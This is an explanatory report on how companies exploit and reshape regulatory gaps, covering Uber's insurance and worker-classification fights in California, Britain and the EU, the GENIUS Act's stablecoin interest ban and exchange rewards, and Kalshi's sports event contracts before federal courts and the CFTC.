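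*Looking Back On The Impact Of The First Uber Wrongful Death Lawsuit* (Dolan, 2017), by the family's lawyer, puts their medical bills alone at more than $500,000. Muzaffar had no assets beyond the legal minimum of personal insurance, which was then $30,000 for all the injuries in one accident, or about 6 per cent of those bills, and the insurer could argue that it owed nothing. The family sued Uber, which settled in 2015. A jury convicted Muzaffar of misdemeanour vehicular manslaughter in 2018 (Shoot, 2018, *Ex-Uber Driver Convicted of Vehicular Manslaughter in San Francisco Lawsuit*).

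In September 2013, only three months before the crash, the Public Utilities Commission had required the companies to insure drivers while they were providing the service, but it had not settled whether waiting for a request counted. The limits of each policy were sensible, but they left a gap between the two policies.

Uber widened its own cover within months, and California closed the gap when Assemblywoman Susan Bonilla's bill, AB 2293, became law on 17 September 2014, less than nine months after the crash. The bill's sponsors were two insurance trade associations, according to the California Legislature (2014) analysis for the Senate floor. They wanted to keep Uber's risks out of ordinary motorists' policies. (Some insurers have begun to write exclusions for errors by AI systems, for much the same reason.) According to the R Street Institute's *California Senate panel lowers insurance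 requirement for TNCs*, an earlier draft of the bill treated all time with the app on as commercial and required $750,000 of cover. Uber and Lyft accepted the bill after legislators cut the figure for waiting time.

The final amount is low for the accident that prompted it. Insurance would now pay at most $300,000 for injuries in a crash like the Lius', roughly 60 per cent of the family's medical bills, but up to $1 million if there had been a passenger in the back seat. But everyone involved wanted a clear line, and the only real disagreement was over the amount. There was no such agreement in the dispute about employment.

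### The ABC test and Proposition 22

Dynamex, a parcel courier company, turned its employed drivers into contractors in 2004 to save money. The drivers sued, and on 30 April 2018 the California Supreme Court replaced the nine-factor test with a shorter one. Under the new test, a worker is presumed to be an employee unless the company proves that (A) the worker is free from its control, (B) the work is outside its usual business, and (C) the worker customarily runs an independent business doing the same kind of work (Farella Braun + Martel, *California Supreme Court Adopts New Independent Contractor Classification Test*). Fourteen other jurisdictions already used this "ABC" standard, according to the American Constitution Society's *All California Companies Should Mind Their ABCs in Classifying Workers* (2018).

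A company has to pass all three parts of the test. Uber could argue that it did not control its drivers, since they choose when to log in. Part B was much harder, because Uber would have to persuade a court that carrying passengers was not its usual business. It maintained that it was a technology company and that the drivers were its customers. Uber would also fail part C for most drivers, because they had no driving business apart from the apps.

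The *Dynamex* ruling applied only to California's wage orders, which set minimum pay, overtime and breaks. In 2019 the legislature passed AB5, which extended the test to unemployment insurance and workers' compensation and exempted a long list of occupations, including doctors, lawyers and estate agents. Uber and Lyft did not reclassify their drivers when the law took effect in January 2020. The state sued, and that August a judge ordered them to comply. The companies threatened to suspend service in California, and an appeals court paused the order.

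The companies had meanwhile written Proposition 22, a ballot measure that made app-based drivers contractors if the companies met certain conditions. These included a pay floor of 120 per cent of the minimum wage, but only for the time between accepting a request and finishing the trip. Gig companies spent $224 million on the measure, according to a CalMatters headline listed in GMSR's *California Supreme Court Watch*. About 59 per cent of voters approved it in November 2020. The legislature can amend it only by a seven-eighths vote.

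A union and several drivers challenged Proposition 22, arguing that California's constitution gives the legislature power over workers' compensation. Judge Frank Roesch struck the measure down entirely, and an appeals court restored most of it. On 25 July 2024 the state Supreme Court unanimously upheld the classification of drivers as contractors. The court left a second challenge for later, so the legislature may yet test how far the measure restricts it (Horvitz & Levy, *Supreme Court rejects a challenge to Prop. 22, defers judgment on another*, 2024).

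In October 2025 the governor signed two linked bills. One allowed ride-hailing drivers to form unions and bargain while remaining contractors. The other cut the uninsured and underinsured motorist cover that companies must carry from $1 million to $60,000 a person and $300,000 an accident. Labour law and insurance law had become linked by accident in 2013, and by 2025 politicians were trading changes in one for changes in the other.

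### Changing the law as a business plan

Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry's *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017) calls this kind of company a regulatory entrepreneur, meaning that changing the law is a significant part of its business plan. A firm engaged in regulatory arbitrage instead takes the rules as fixed and arranges its business to fall under the lighter ones. Uber could start in the gap between taxi and limousine law, but it could not stay there for long at the size its investors wanted unless the rules changed.

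In Pollman and Barry's account, such a firm starts operating in a legal grey area, or in plain breach of the law, without asking permission. It grows until a ban would anger many voters, then gets its users to lobby for it. In July 2015, when New York's mayor proposed to limit the number of ride-hailing cars, Uber added a view to its app, with the mayor's name on it, that showed customers the long waits Uber predicted. The city dropped the plan. In Austin, Texas, voters rejected Uber and Lyft's measure on driver background checks in May 2016, and both companies left. A year later the state legislature overrode the city's rules and they came back.

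The theory helps forecasters identify gaps that are likely to stay open after regulators notice them. In these cases the product is popular, the rules are local, and the people who lose, such as taxi owners, are fewer than the users. The theory is less useful for predicting how long a company's victory will last. New York imposed a cap after all in 2018, when its streets were more crowded and drivers were poorer. The best-known examples are also companies that survived long enough to become famous, so the strategy probably looks more reliable than it is.

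### Britain and the European Union

Uber did worse in Britain, where it had to defend its contracts in court and had no ballot measure to fall back on. British employment law has a category between employee and self-employed, the "worker", who gets the minimum wage and paid holiday but not all the rights of an employee. Yaseen Aslam, James Farrar and other drivers claimed to be workers. SCL's *Uber's app means drivers are workers, says Supreme Court* (2021) recounts Uber's reply that it was only a booking agent and that each driver contracted directly with the passenger.

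On 19 February 2021 the UK Supreme Court (2021) unanimously rejected Uber's appeal and upheld the finding that a driver was working whenever the app was on, the car was in the driver's licensed territory and the driver was willing to take trips. That includes time spent waiting for a trip, which Uber's insurance had not covered in San Francisco and which Proposition 22 leaves unpaid. Uber then gave its roughly 70,000 British drivers holiday pay and a minimum wage, but counted the wage only from the moment a driver accepted a trip. It kept operating in Britain, which suggests that contractor status had mainly lowered the cost of the service rather than made it possible.

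The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 presumes an employment relationship where facts point to "direction and control", and the platform must then prove otherwise. Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. The European Commission had first proposed five criteria, any two of which would trigger the presumption. Governments could not agree on a list, and the final text refers to each country's own law and practice. Wolters Kluwer's *Implementing the Presumption of Employment of the Platform Work Directive* criticises the result as vague.

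The presumption also does not apply in tax, criminal or social security proceedings unless a country chooses to extend it. A courier could therefore be treated as an employee when claiming holiday pay but as self-employed when the authorities work out social security contributions. For contracts already running at the deadline, the presumption applies only from that date.

Four of the 27 EU countries met the directive's deadline: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026). Lithuania's parliament voted on 1 December, one day before the deadline, and the changes start in January, according to 15min's *Nuo sausio*. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, adds that Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status and that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive.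 France had said it would be late. Germany and Denmark had not published a draft, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Simet and Bacciarelli are Human Rights Watch researchers who want the Commission to take late governments to court.

Meeting the deadline may not change much. Tähismaa (2026), in *Valitsus*, reported that Estonia's economy minister called his bill a minimal version of the directive and said the aim was not to force anyone to become an employee. *Новые требования к платформам не пугают Bolt и Wolt* (2026), in the Estonian business paper Деловые ведомости, reported that the delivery and ride-hailing companies Bolt and Wolt expected to carry on much as before.

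Platforms that lose disputes over workers' status can also reorganise the work. *Курьеры и таксисты платформ* (Деловые ведомости, 2026) reported on a legal analysis for Estonia's parliamentary foresight centre, which found that drivers and couriers had won most European court cases and that the platforms had then changed how they arranged the work. In one such arrangement, used in German food delivery, a subcontractor employs the courier on paper while the platform still runs the job. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports a call from the Bundesrat, the chamber of Germany's state governments, to make the platforms employ couriers directly. The directive requires equal protection for workers hired through intermediaries but leaves the means to each country. This repeats Kane's cycle, with platforms now avoiding the rules by changing who employs the worker instead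 of how the worker is classified.

Rules that do not depend on employment status are harder to avoid in this way. The directive's limits on automated monitoring and its rights to information about automated decisions cover everyone who works through a platform, including contractors. Data protection law also applies regardless of employment status. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million over automated suspensions of drivers, without anyone having to decide whether the drivers were employees.

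### What drivers earn and what riders gain

Estimates of drivers' pay differ mostly because researchers treat waiting time and car costs differently. At the $13 minimum wage that applied to large employers in 2020, Proposition 22's pay floor is $15.60 an hour. A driver who spends a third of the time waiting is guaranteed $10.40 for each hour logged in, before most of the costs of the car. Ken Jacobs and Michael Reich, of the University of California, Berkeley, subtracted those costs and the taxes and benefits that an employer would have paid, and got $5.64. Their figure estimates the guaranteed minimum, and many drivers earn more.

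A survey by the health charity Médecins du Monde found that about 1,000 couriers in Paris and Bordeaux earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, around a third of the French minimum wage, as Simet and Bacciarelli report. More than half had gone a whole day without a proper meal in the past year because they could not afford one. The survey may have reached the poorest couriers more easily than others, but the reported earnings are still far below the legal minimum.

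Drivers value choosing their hours. In *The Value of Flexible Work* (2019), Keith Chen and colleagues used Uber's hourly records to estimate the lowest pay drivers would accept for working at different times. They concluded that drivers gained more than twice as much from Uber's flexible arrangement as they would have from less flexible work.

*Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus* (2016), by Peter Cohen and colleagues, some of whom worked at Uber, is the best-known estimate of how much riders gain from the service. Uber multiplies its fares when demand is high and rounds the multiplier, so two riders in nearly identical conditions can see noticeably different prices. The paper used the share of riders who booked at each price to estimate how much a ride was worth to them. In four American cities in 2015, riders gained about $1.60 beyond the fare for every dollar they spent, or $2.9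 billion in total. Part of this gain came from investors, since Uber was losing money, and part came at the expense of taxi owners. A New York taxi licence sold for over $1 million in 2014 and for less than $200,000 four years later.

With a gain that large, most riders would still come out ahead if employment rights raised fares by a fifth. Drivers would face a harder trade-off, because a company that must pay them for waiting time has a reason to let fewer of them wait. In 2018 New York City adopted a rule that raises drivers' pay rates when they spend more of their time without passengers. Uber and Lyft responded by locking drivers out of their apps at quiet times.

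## Crypto: a ban on stablecoin interest that binds only issuers

A crypto token is an entry on a shared digital ledger that its owner can transfer to someone else. For about a decade, American regulators and companies argued over which laws applied to tokens. There were three candidate regimes, and whether each one applied depended on a different fact about the token.

Whether securities law applies to a token depends on how it is sold. Under the Supreme Court's 1946 *Howey* decision, a sale is an investment contract if buyers put money into a common enterprise and expect a profit from other people's efforts. The seller must then register with the SEC or qualify for an exemption. Commodities law depends on what is traded. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regards bitcoin as a commodity, but it mainly supervises futures and other derivatives, and in ordinary sales it can act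 only against fraud and manipulation. Money-transfer law depends on what a company does. A business that accepts value from one person and passes it to another needs a licence in nearly every state.

An exchange with a full set of money-transfer licences could therefore run a large token market that no federal agency supervised, unless the SEC proved in court that particular tokens were securities. The bills meant to settle the matter also differ. The law firm Paul Hastings noted that the definition in one Senate committee's draft depended on whether people could transfer a token without an intermediary, while the House had passed a different definition.

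Congress did settle the status of stablecoins, the tokens meant to stay at one dollar. Under the GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed on 18 July 2025, a payment stablecoin is neither a security nor a commodity, as Gibson Dunn's *The GENIUS Act* explains. Issuers must hold a dollar of safe assets, such as bank deposits and short-term Treasury bills, for every coin. Those assets earn interest, and banks did not want stablecoin customers to receive it.

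### What the ban covers

Section 4 of the Act bars permitted issuers from giving "the holder of any payment stablecoin any form of interest or yield" if the payment is "solely" for holding, using or keeping the coin. The ban does not cover a crypto exchange that sells and stores other companies' coins, because the exchange is not an issuer.

Most people buy stablecoins from an exchange and leave them there, so they have no direct dealings with the issuer. The Congressional Research Service's *The Stablecoin Yield Debate* (2026) describes how money passes from issuer to customer for USDC, the second-largest stablecoin. Its issuer, Circle, earns interest on the reserves and pays part of it to the exchange Coinbase, in proportion to the USDC that Coinbase's customers keep there. Coinbase then pays its customers "rewards". Some other issuers reportedly give exchanges a marketing budget, which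 can also reach customers as rewards.

Congress did not define "holder". If the holder is the customer, Circle pays the holder nothing and complies with the Act. If the holder is the exchange that has custody of the coins, Circle may be breaking the law each time it sends Coinbase a share of the interest.

### A worked sum on $10,000

In October 2026 Coinbase was offering up to 3.5 per cent a year on USDC, while the average American savings account paid 0.38 per cent, according to ABC News' *Cryptocurrency companies can keep paying interest-like rewards* (2026). David Krause reported in the online journal ProMarket in 2026 that Coinbase's rewards had stayed about 0.20 to 0.25 percentage points below the yield on three-month Treasury bills. The table adds the larger gap to Coinbase's 3.5 per cent and so assumes that the reserves earn 3.75 per cent.

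| $10,000 for one year | USDC kept at the exchange | USDC in the customer's own digital wallet | Average savings account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest on the reserves | $375 | $375 | Not applicable |
| Issuer and exchange keep | $25 | $375 | Not applicable |
| Customer receives | $350 | $0 | $38 |
| Federal deposit insurance | No | No | Yes |

The ban costs the customer $350 only if she holds the coins herself, so it gives savers a reason to leave their coins with an exchange, which takes a cut. Krause attributes the whole $25 to Coinbase, but his comparison of Treasury yields with advertised rewards cannot show how Circle and Coinbase divide the difference.

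This is regulatory arbitrage, and Krause notes that it took little ingenuity. He reconstructed Coinbase's advertised rates from archived web pages covering January 2024 to January 2026. Coinbase passed on about 95.6 per cent of each change in Treasury yields to customers, usually about a week later, and he found no statistically significant break after the Act passed. His figures show that the rewards behave like interest, but they are a poor test of his conclusion that the prohibition failed, because it does not take effect until 18 January 2027.

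### Who saw the opening before the Act passed

The gap was visible well before July 2025. According to Krause's data, Coinbase was paying rewards linked to Treasury yields 18 months earlier. The Senate bill of 5 May 2025 already made the restriction a condition on issuers and did not mention the exchanges that were paying rewards to customers.

On 5 June 2025, six weeks before the president signed the Act, Senator John Hickenlooper submitted an amendment that would have closed most of the gap (Congressional Record, 2025). It would have extended the ban to issuers' affiliates and to anything they paid "directly or indirectly", added "rewards" to the forbidden payments, and removed the word "solely". It also told regulators to write rules identifying the activities that remained lawful. Coinbase is probably not legally an affiliate of Circle, but a ban on indirect payments would have given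 regulators a strong argument against the arrangement between them. The amendment did not become part of the Act.

The Congressional Research Service records that lawmakers first omitted restrictions on yield, then added them, and then weakened them as the bill moved through Congress, so the gap is hard to call an oversight. Krause calls it a familiar legislative compromise in which banks got a ban and exchanges kept their rewards. Shortly after the Act passed, Lee Reiners of Duke University noted that it did not define "holder", and bank trade groups then pressed regulators to interpret the ban broadly.

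### Attempts to close it

In January 2026 the Senate Banking Committee published a draft that would have stopped exchanges from paying customers for holding stablecoins, but allowed rewards for spending them. The draft was part of the CLARITY Act, a bill that would set federal rules for crypto markets. On 14 January Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said the company could not support it. The committee called off its session on the bill within hours.

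The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and will supervise many stablecoin issuers, proposed a different approach on 25 February. It would presume that an issuer was breaking the ban if the issuer had an arrangement with an affiliate or related company that paid interest to holders, though the issuer could try to prove otherwise. According to Manatt's *OCC Issues First Substantive Rulemaking Under the Genius Act*, the proposal was aimed at Circle's arrangement with Coinbase and a similar one between the issuer Paxos and the payment company PayPal. The OCC expected companies to find other ways round the ban and, according to the law firm Steptoe, planned to deal with those case by case.

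On 1 May, Senators Thom Tillis (Republican) and Angela Alsobrooks (Democrat) agreed on new wording for the CLARITY Act that would bar rewards "economically or functionally equivalent" to interest on a bank deposit but allow rewards for genuine activity. Coinbase's policy chief said the wording preserved rewards based on real use (Brett, 2026). Bank trade groups said the text "falls short" because exchanges could still run membership schemes and base rewards on customers' balances (National Law Review, *Stablecoin Yield Saga*, 2026).

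The banks' objection was sound. The law firm Croke Fairchild's *A Yield-Ban Loophole?* (2026) finds that the clause let an exchange calculate a reward from the customer's balance, provided that the customer did some qualifying activity. Making payments and taking part in a loyalty programme both qualified. An exchange could therefore ask the customer in the table to buy one coffee a month with USDC, then pay her 3.5 per cent on the full $10,000, which is the same $350.

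The bill also prohibited evasion and gave the SEC, the CFTC and the Treasury a year to write detailed rules, which could have required the reward to bear some proportion to the activity. But a company that had relied on the exception in good faith would generally have had 90 days to change its programme without a penalty, so it would have risked little by testing the limits.

The compromise has not become law. On 15 September a Senate motion to take up the CLARITY Act failed 49 to 50, short of the 60 votes it needed. Four Republicans joined the Democrats against it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). The vote was procedural, as EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) stresses, so senators neither decided in favour of rewards nor settled any other part of the bill.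 Many Democrats had made their support depend on ethics rules covering President Trump's crypto businesses, according to Crypto in America's *New Clarity Act text lands before key Senate vote* (2026).

Five weeks later, on 21 October, the OCC issued its final rule without the presumption and said it would judge arrangements case by case. News reports differ on the effect. Roll Call's *Stablecoin yield rule revives crypto vs. banking industry fight* (2026) reported that exchanges still could not reward customers simply for holding a stablecoin, while an Associated Press report carried by ABC News said exchanges could continue to pass on the interest. The American Bankers Association shares the second view and complained that the rule would "preserve the status quo". The clearest change is that the OCC now has to show that an issuer's arrangement is unlawful, whereas under the proposal the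 issuer would have had to show that it was lawful. The rule takes effect on the same day as the Act, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026).

The CLARITY Act is still pending and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Roll Call quoted a lawyer who thought a "skinny" version might pass in the weeks after the November elections. Fortune (2026) warned in July that government funding and defence bills could crowd out the bill. The latest Senate text would let regulators halt rewards if banks with less than $10 billion in assets suffered serious deposit losses.

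### Forecasts of the effect on banks

Estimates of what stablecoins could do to banks run from trillions of dollars to almost nothing. They measure different things.

| Estimate | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $6.6 trillion | A Treasury advisory committee | All the money in US transactional accounts, which the committee considers "at risk" |
| $182 billion to $908 billion by 2030 | Citigroup | Deposits displaced if stablecoins grow to between $0.5 trillion and $3.7 trillion |
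| $65 billion to $1.26 trillion | A study cited by the Congressional Research Service | Fall in bank lending because of stablecoins |
| About 0.02 per cent | The White House Council of Economic Advisers | Rise in bank lending if the government banned rewards |

The $6.6 trillion figure is the total pool of deposits that could move, so it would be a forecast only if every dollar moved. About $281 billion of stablecoins existed in March 2026, so the market would have to grow more than twentyfold and draw all of the new money from American bank accounts. Citigroup allows for other sources of growth, and at the top of its two ranges, about a quarter of the stablecoins replace bank deposits. The Congressional Research Service notes that foreign savers, people sending money abroad and criminals also use stablecoins, and most of their money would not have been in an American bank.

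Losing deposits is also different from losing the ability to lend. Suppose a customer withdraws $100 from a community bank to buy USDC. If Circle puts the $100 in another bank, total deposits are unchanged, although the money is now part of one company's very large balance. If Circle buys a Treasury bill instead, the seller receives $100 and will probably deposit it in a bank. In both cases the community bank loses the money but the banking system keeps most of it, so forecasters who look at the whole system will expect a much smaller effect than small banks do. Issuers hold anywhere from less than 2 per cent to all of their reserves as bank deposits.

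Another reason the White House figure is small is that it isolates the effect of rewards, while Citigroup's estimate covers stablecoin growth for any reason, including use in payments by people and, increasingly, by AI agents.

Banks can respond by paying depositors more. *Are stablecoins and bank deposits substitutes?* (Aldasoro, 2026) found that increases in deposit rates predicted slower growth in stablecoins, using weekly American data from January 2019 to June 2025. But matching Coinbase's 3.5 per cent would cost a bank $312 more a year on a $10,000 deposit than paying the average savings rate, so banks could keep their deposits and still lose much of their profit.

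The outcome also depends on interest rates, as it did for money market funds. If Treasury bills paid 1 per cent, a reward of about 0.75 per cent would attract far fewer people. Past behaviour may also be a poor guide if AI agents begin to move their users' cash to the best rate. Banks have already started to limit such agents, according to International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026).

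### Loophole or competition

The Financial Services Forum and other bank trade groups argue that Congress intended a broad ban, which loses its purpose if an exchange can pay the same interest under another name. Consumer advocates, who usually oppose the banks, agree with them. Better Markets, one such group, told the Associated Press that the OCC had given stablecoin issuers a "free pass" to do what banks do without the protections that make banks safe. Rewards look much like interest on a savings account, so customers may not realise that they have no deposit insurance. Like money market funds, stablecoins are also open to runs, and their issuers, unlike banks, cannot borrow from the Federal Reserve in an emergency.

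On the other side, Gutierrez argues in *The Anticompetitive Effects of Closing the GENIUS Act's Rewards "Loophole"* that rewards push banks to pay savers more. He cites a Cornell University study that called fears of mass withdrawals "unfounded", and points out that Congress responded to money market funds by lifting the caps on deposit interest rather than banning the funds. That history also supports the banks' argument, since the government had to rescue the funds in 2008 and 2020. The Congressional Research Service notes that a ban on stablecoin interest leaves customers immediately worse off, because the issuer would probably keep the interest as profit.

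The argument from Congress's intent is the weakest part of the banks' case, because senators had the Hickenlooper amendment in front of them and passed the Act without it. Their safety argument is better, although it does not depend on interest alone, since a customer who earns nothing on USDC is just as uninsured as one who earns 3.5 per cent. Interest attracts more customers and larger balances, which would make a run more damaging. Clearer warnings would help customers who misunderstand the risk but would do little to prevent a run.

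Securities law could still apply to the rewards, although the GENIUS Act excludes the coin from it. Krause argues that the combined product, in which Circle manages the reserves and Coinbase distributes the income, meets the *Howey* test because customers can expect a profit from the two companies' work. In February 2022 the SEC reached a $100 million settlement with the crypto lender BlockFi over its interest-paying accounts. BlockFi lent its customers' tokens to other firms, so customers faced the risk that borrowers would not repay. Coinbase's rewards come from interest on Treasury bills and bank deposits, so the BlockFi settlement does not establish that they are securities.

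## Prediction markets: sports bets sold as federal derivatives

Fintech apps, ride-hailing and stablecoin rewards grew in regulatory gaps, whereas prediction markets fall under two regimes that claim the same activity. When an American buys a contract that pays out if a football team wins, state regulators regard it as a bet, which only a licensed company may take. The CFTC regards it as a derivative, a financial contract whose value depends on something else, and claims the sole right to regulate it. Maryland wants to enforce its betting laws against Kalshi, an exchange that sells these contracts nationwide, while the CFTC has been pressing exchanges to ease their geographic restrictions, according to The Defiant's *Kalshi Loses Maryland Sports-Betting Appeal in Split Ruling* (2026).

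An event contract typically pays a fixed sum to one side if something happens and to the other side if it does not. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the Las Vegas Raiders win by more than 7.5 points is trading at 40 cents. A customer who buys 100 of them pays $40, and whoever takes the other side pays $60. If the Raiders win by eight, the customer receives the $100. Either side can sell before the game ends at the current price. In *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, compared this contract with a bet on the same result at Caesars Sportsbook and found no difference that matters.

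### The rules behind the product

Exchanges once needed the CFTC's approval to list a new futures contract, and the contract had to meet a public-interest standard. A 2000 law ended both requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*. An exchange can now "self-certify" that a new contract complies with the law and open it for trading on the next business day.

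The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction over "swaps" traded on exchanges it has approved, which are the only places ordinary people may trade them. Banks and companies mainly used swaps to exchange cash flows, such as fixed interest payments for variable ones, but the Act's definition also covers any contract whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". The Act let the CFTC block event contracts involving crime, terrorism, assassination, war or "gaming" if it found them contrary to the public interest. In 2011 the agency prohibited exchanges from listing such contracts at all.

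A 1992 federal law stopped states from authorising sports betting until the Supreme Court struck it down in *Murphy v. NCAA* in 2018. By July 2025 nearly 40 states had legalised it in some form, each with its own licences, taxes and age limits. A sportsbook therefore needed dozens of licences to operate in all of those states, and it could not operate in the rest.

Kalshi needed only its federal designation, which the CFTC had granted in 2020 after a nine-month review. According to the Third Circuit's opinion in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Flaherty* (2026), a competitor began offering sports contracts in December 2024, and Kalshi certified its own a month later. Customers could soon trade on the winner of a game, the points margin, a player's touchdowns or the opening song of the Super Bowl halftime show. Kalshi advertised itself as the first app to offer "legal sports betting in all 50 states".

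The CFTC could have opened a review of these contracts but never did. A review would have been a poor remedy anyway, because it can take up to 90 days and a contract on Sunday's football pays out weeks before that deadline. KPMG's *Prediction Markets* notes the same weakness in the CFTC's 2026 proposal, under which a contract could trade before the agency found it contrary to the public interest.

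Sports made up more than 90 per cent of Kalshi's trades in 2025 and 95 per cent of its revenue. Americans bet almost $150 billion on sports in 2024, according to a brief from 39 states that the Ninth Circuit cites, so Kalshi entered a large market with established, tax-paying competitors.

### What each side argues

Kalshi argues that the result of a game has economic consequences for sponsors, broadcasters and host cities, so a contract on the result is a swap. It says that only the CFTC may regulate swaps traded on an approved exchange, and that under the Constitution federal law overrides conflicting state law. The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, accepted this. It held that Congress had taken over the regulation of trading on approved exchanges, a much narrower field than gambling. It also pointed out that Congress created the CFTC in 1974 to replace a patchwork of state rules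 on futures, and that state bans on event contracts would bring the patchwork back.

The states' best reply is that if Kalshi is right, a bet at Caesars is a swap too, because the definition doesn't exclude contracts sold by a casino. Ordinary people may not trade swaps outside an approved exchange, so everyone who placed such a bet would be breaking federal law. Judge Roth, dissenting in the Third Circuit, thought even a wager on a neighbourhood ping-pong match would be a swap on Kalshi's reading. Her colleagues called such cases far-fetched and noted that the CFTC and the SEC could exclude them from the definition. The Ninth Circuit was not satisfied with that answer, because the agencies would need to exclude those bets only if Congress had included them. The court also noted that Kalshi already offered trading on table tennis.

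The Ninth Circuit also relied on ordinary usage, in which the World Series is an event and a Dodgers victory is its outcome. This argument is less convincing, because a victory is also something that happens, and Roth conceded that the contracts "fit comfortably" within a plain reading of the definition. The court was more convincing when it doubted that Congress had given a derivatives regulator authority over sports betting, without saying so, in a Wall Street reform bill.

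### Four appeals courts

Kalshi has lost in three of the four federal appeals courts that have ruled. All four rulings were on preliminary injunctions, so the judges assessed how likely Kalshi was to win, and final judgments are still to come.

| Court | Date in 2026 | State | Vote | Ruled for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit | 6 April | New Jersey | 2–1 | Kalshi |
| Ninth Circuit | 28 August | Nevada | 3–0 | The state |
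| Sixth Circuit | Late September | Ohio and Tennessee | 3–0 | The states |
| Fourth Circuit | Mid-November | Maryland | 2–1 | The state |

The courts that ruled against Kalshi did so on different grounds. The Ninth Circuit accepted that federal law displaces state regulation of genuine swaps on an approved exchange, but Nevada won because the court did not think sports contracts were swaps. The Sixth Circuit agreed that they were not, but also held that federal commodities law would not shield them from state gambling law even if they were (Tupikova, 2026, *Sixth Circuit Rules 3-0 That Ohio and Tennessee Can Enforce Gambling Law*). *Fourth Circuit backs Maryland against Kalshi in markets case* (Halvorsen, 2026) reports the vote in the Fourth Circuit, where the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. A broader official definition of "swap" might therefore help Kalshi in Nevada but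 not in Ohio.

Utah, which bans gambling, has gone beyond a civil order to criminal charges. In late October 2026 the CFTC sued the state to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi. A day later, Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two co-founders with felonies (Vladeck 2026, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*). The founders face prosecution for selling a product that the CFTC says Utah has no power to ban. The CFTC has also sued Louisiana.

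### The CFTC rewrites its rules

In 2024 the CFTC was still opposing Kalshi in court over election contracts. Under the Trump administration it has sided with the exchanges, and in 2026 it has been changing the rules that the courts are interpreting. In February it withdrew a 2024 proposal to specify which event contracts were contrary to the public interest. In June it proposed a definition of "gaming" and a framework that would let many sports contracts trade. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the agency was still worried about contracts that are easy to manipulate.

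*CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (Tupikova, 2026) describes two further rules from October. A final rule excludes bets at licensed sportsbooks from the definition of a swap, and a proposed rule would add event contracts to it. Together they answer the objection about Caesars, since its customers would no longer be breaking federal law. But the same bet on the Raiders would count as a wager in one app and a derivative in another.

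On 4 December the CFTC approved the final version of its June proposal, as Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) reported. The final rule replaces the blanket ban of 2011 with a two-step public-interest test, according to Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026). This weakens the Ninth Circuit's ruling for Nevada, which relied partly on the old ban. One of the judges, Kenneth Lee, left open whether the statute alone would bar gaming contracts. The June proposal was to take effect 60 days after publication, so on the same timetable the old ban would last into February 2027.

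The change does not settle whether sports contracts are swaps. Since 2024 courts have not had to accept an agency's reading of a statute, and the Ninth Circuit refused to defer to the CFTC. But Congress expressly told the CFTC and the SEC to "further define" the term "swap", so courts have more reason than usual to respect a rule on this point. Kalshi has already cited the proposals in asking the full Sixth Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that they "substantially undermine" the ruling, according to Law360's *Kalshi Seeks Full 6th Circ. Review Of Sports Contract Ruling*.

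New Jersey asked the Supreme Court to hear its case in early September, and by 9 November the Court had three petitions from two of the appeals. Ohio, 38 other states, the District of Columbia, a Native American tribe and the National Football League have urged the Court to hear New Jersey's case, according to *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court* (Tupikova, 2026). Two associations of gaming regulators complained that state law does not apply to a Kalshi contract in New Jersey but does apply to the same contract elsewhere.

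Kalshi accepts that the appeals courts disagree but has asked the Supreme Court to wait because of the new CFTC rule, according to ReadWrite's *Kalshi concedes circuit split but asks Supreme Court to wait* (2026). Delay would probably help the company. The Court usually stops adding cases to its current term in January, so if it took the case later, it would not hear argument until at least October 2027. Kalshi could keep selling in New Jersey until then, and the CFTC would have time to finish its definition.

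### What customers gain and lose

In states that have not legalised betting, Kalshi's customers can buy a product that no local company may sell. Elsewhere, the main difference is the structure of the market. A sportsbook sets the odds and takes the other side of its customers' bets. Kalshi says it does neither and has no reason to want its customers to lose. That would be a real advantage, but the Ninth Circuit called the claim "tenuous" because an affiliate, Kalshi Trading, is a significant trader on the exchange. Customers may therefore still lose money to a company related to Kalshi.

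Customers lose the protections that states attach to a betting licence. Many states have detailed rules to protect the public from gambling addiction, and they spend betting taxes on public programmes. New Jersey and Nevada require sports bettors to be 21, while Kalshi launched its sports contracts for customers aged 18 and over. New Jersey also restricts betting on college sport, which was part of its complaint against Kalshi.

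Federal rules for the exchanges are becoming stricter, but they focus on market integrity. From 29 January 2027 exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities and report event contracts much as they report futures (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). The identity data should help investigators catch a player who trades on his own injury, but it will do little for someone who can't stop betting. On 3 December the CFTC also proposed limits on advertising to retail customers.

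Supporters of event contracts say businesses can use them as insurance. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Prediction market exec says gambling fight could reach Supreme Court by June*, links this idea to a Spanish football club accused of placing a $600,000 Kalshi wager on its own relegation. Such a contract would pay out when the club's income fell, like an insurance policy, but it would also reward the club for losing.

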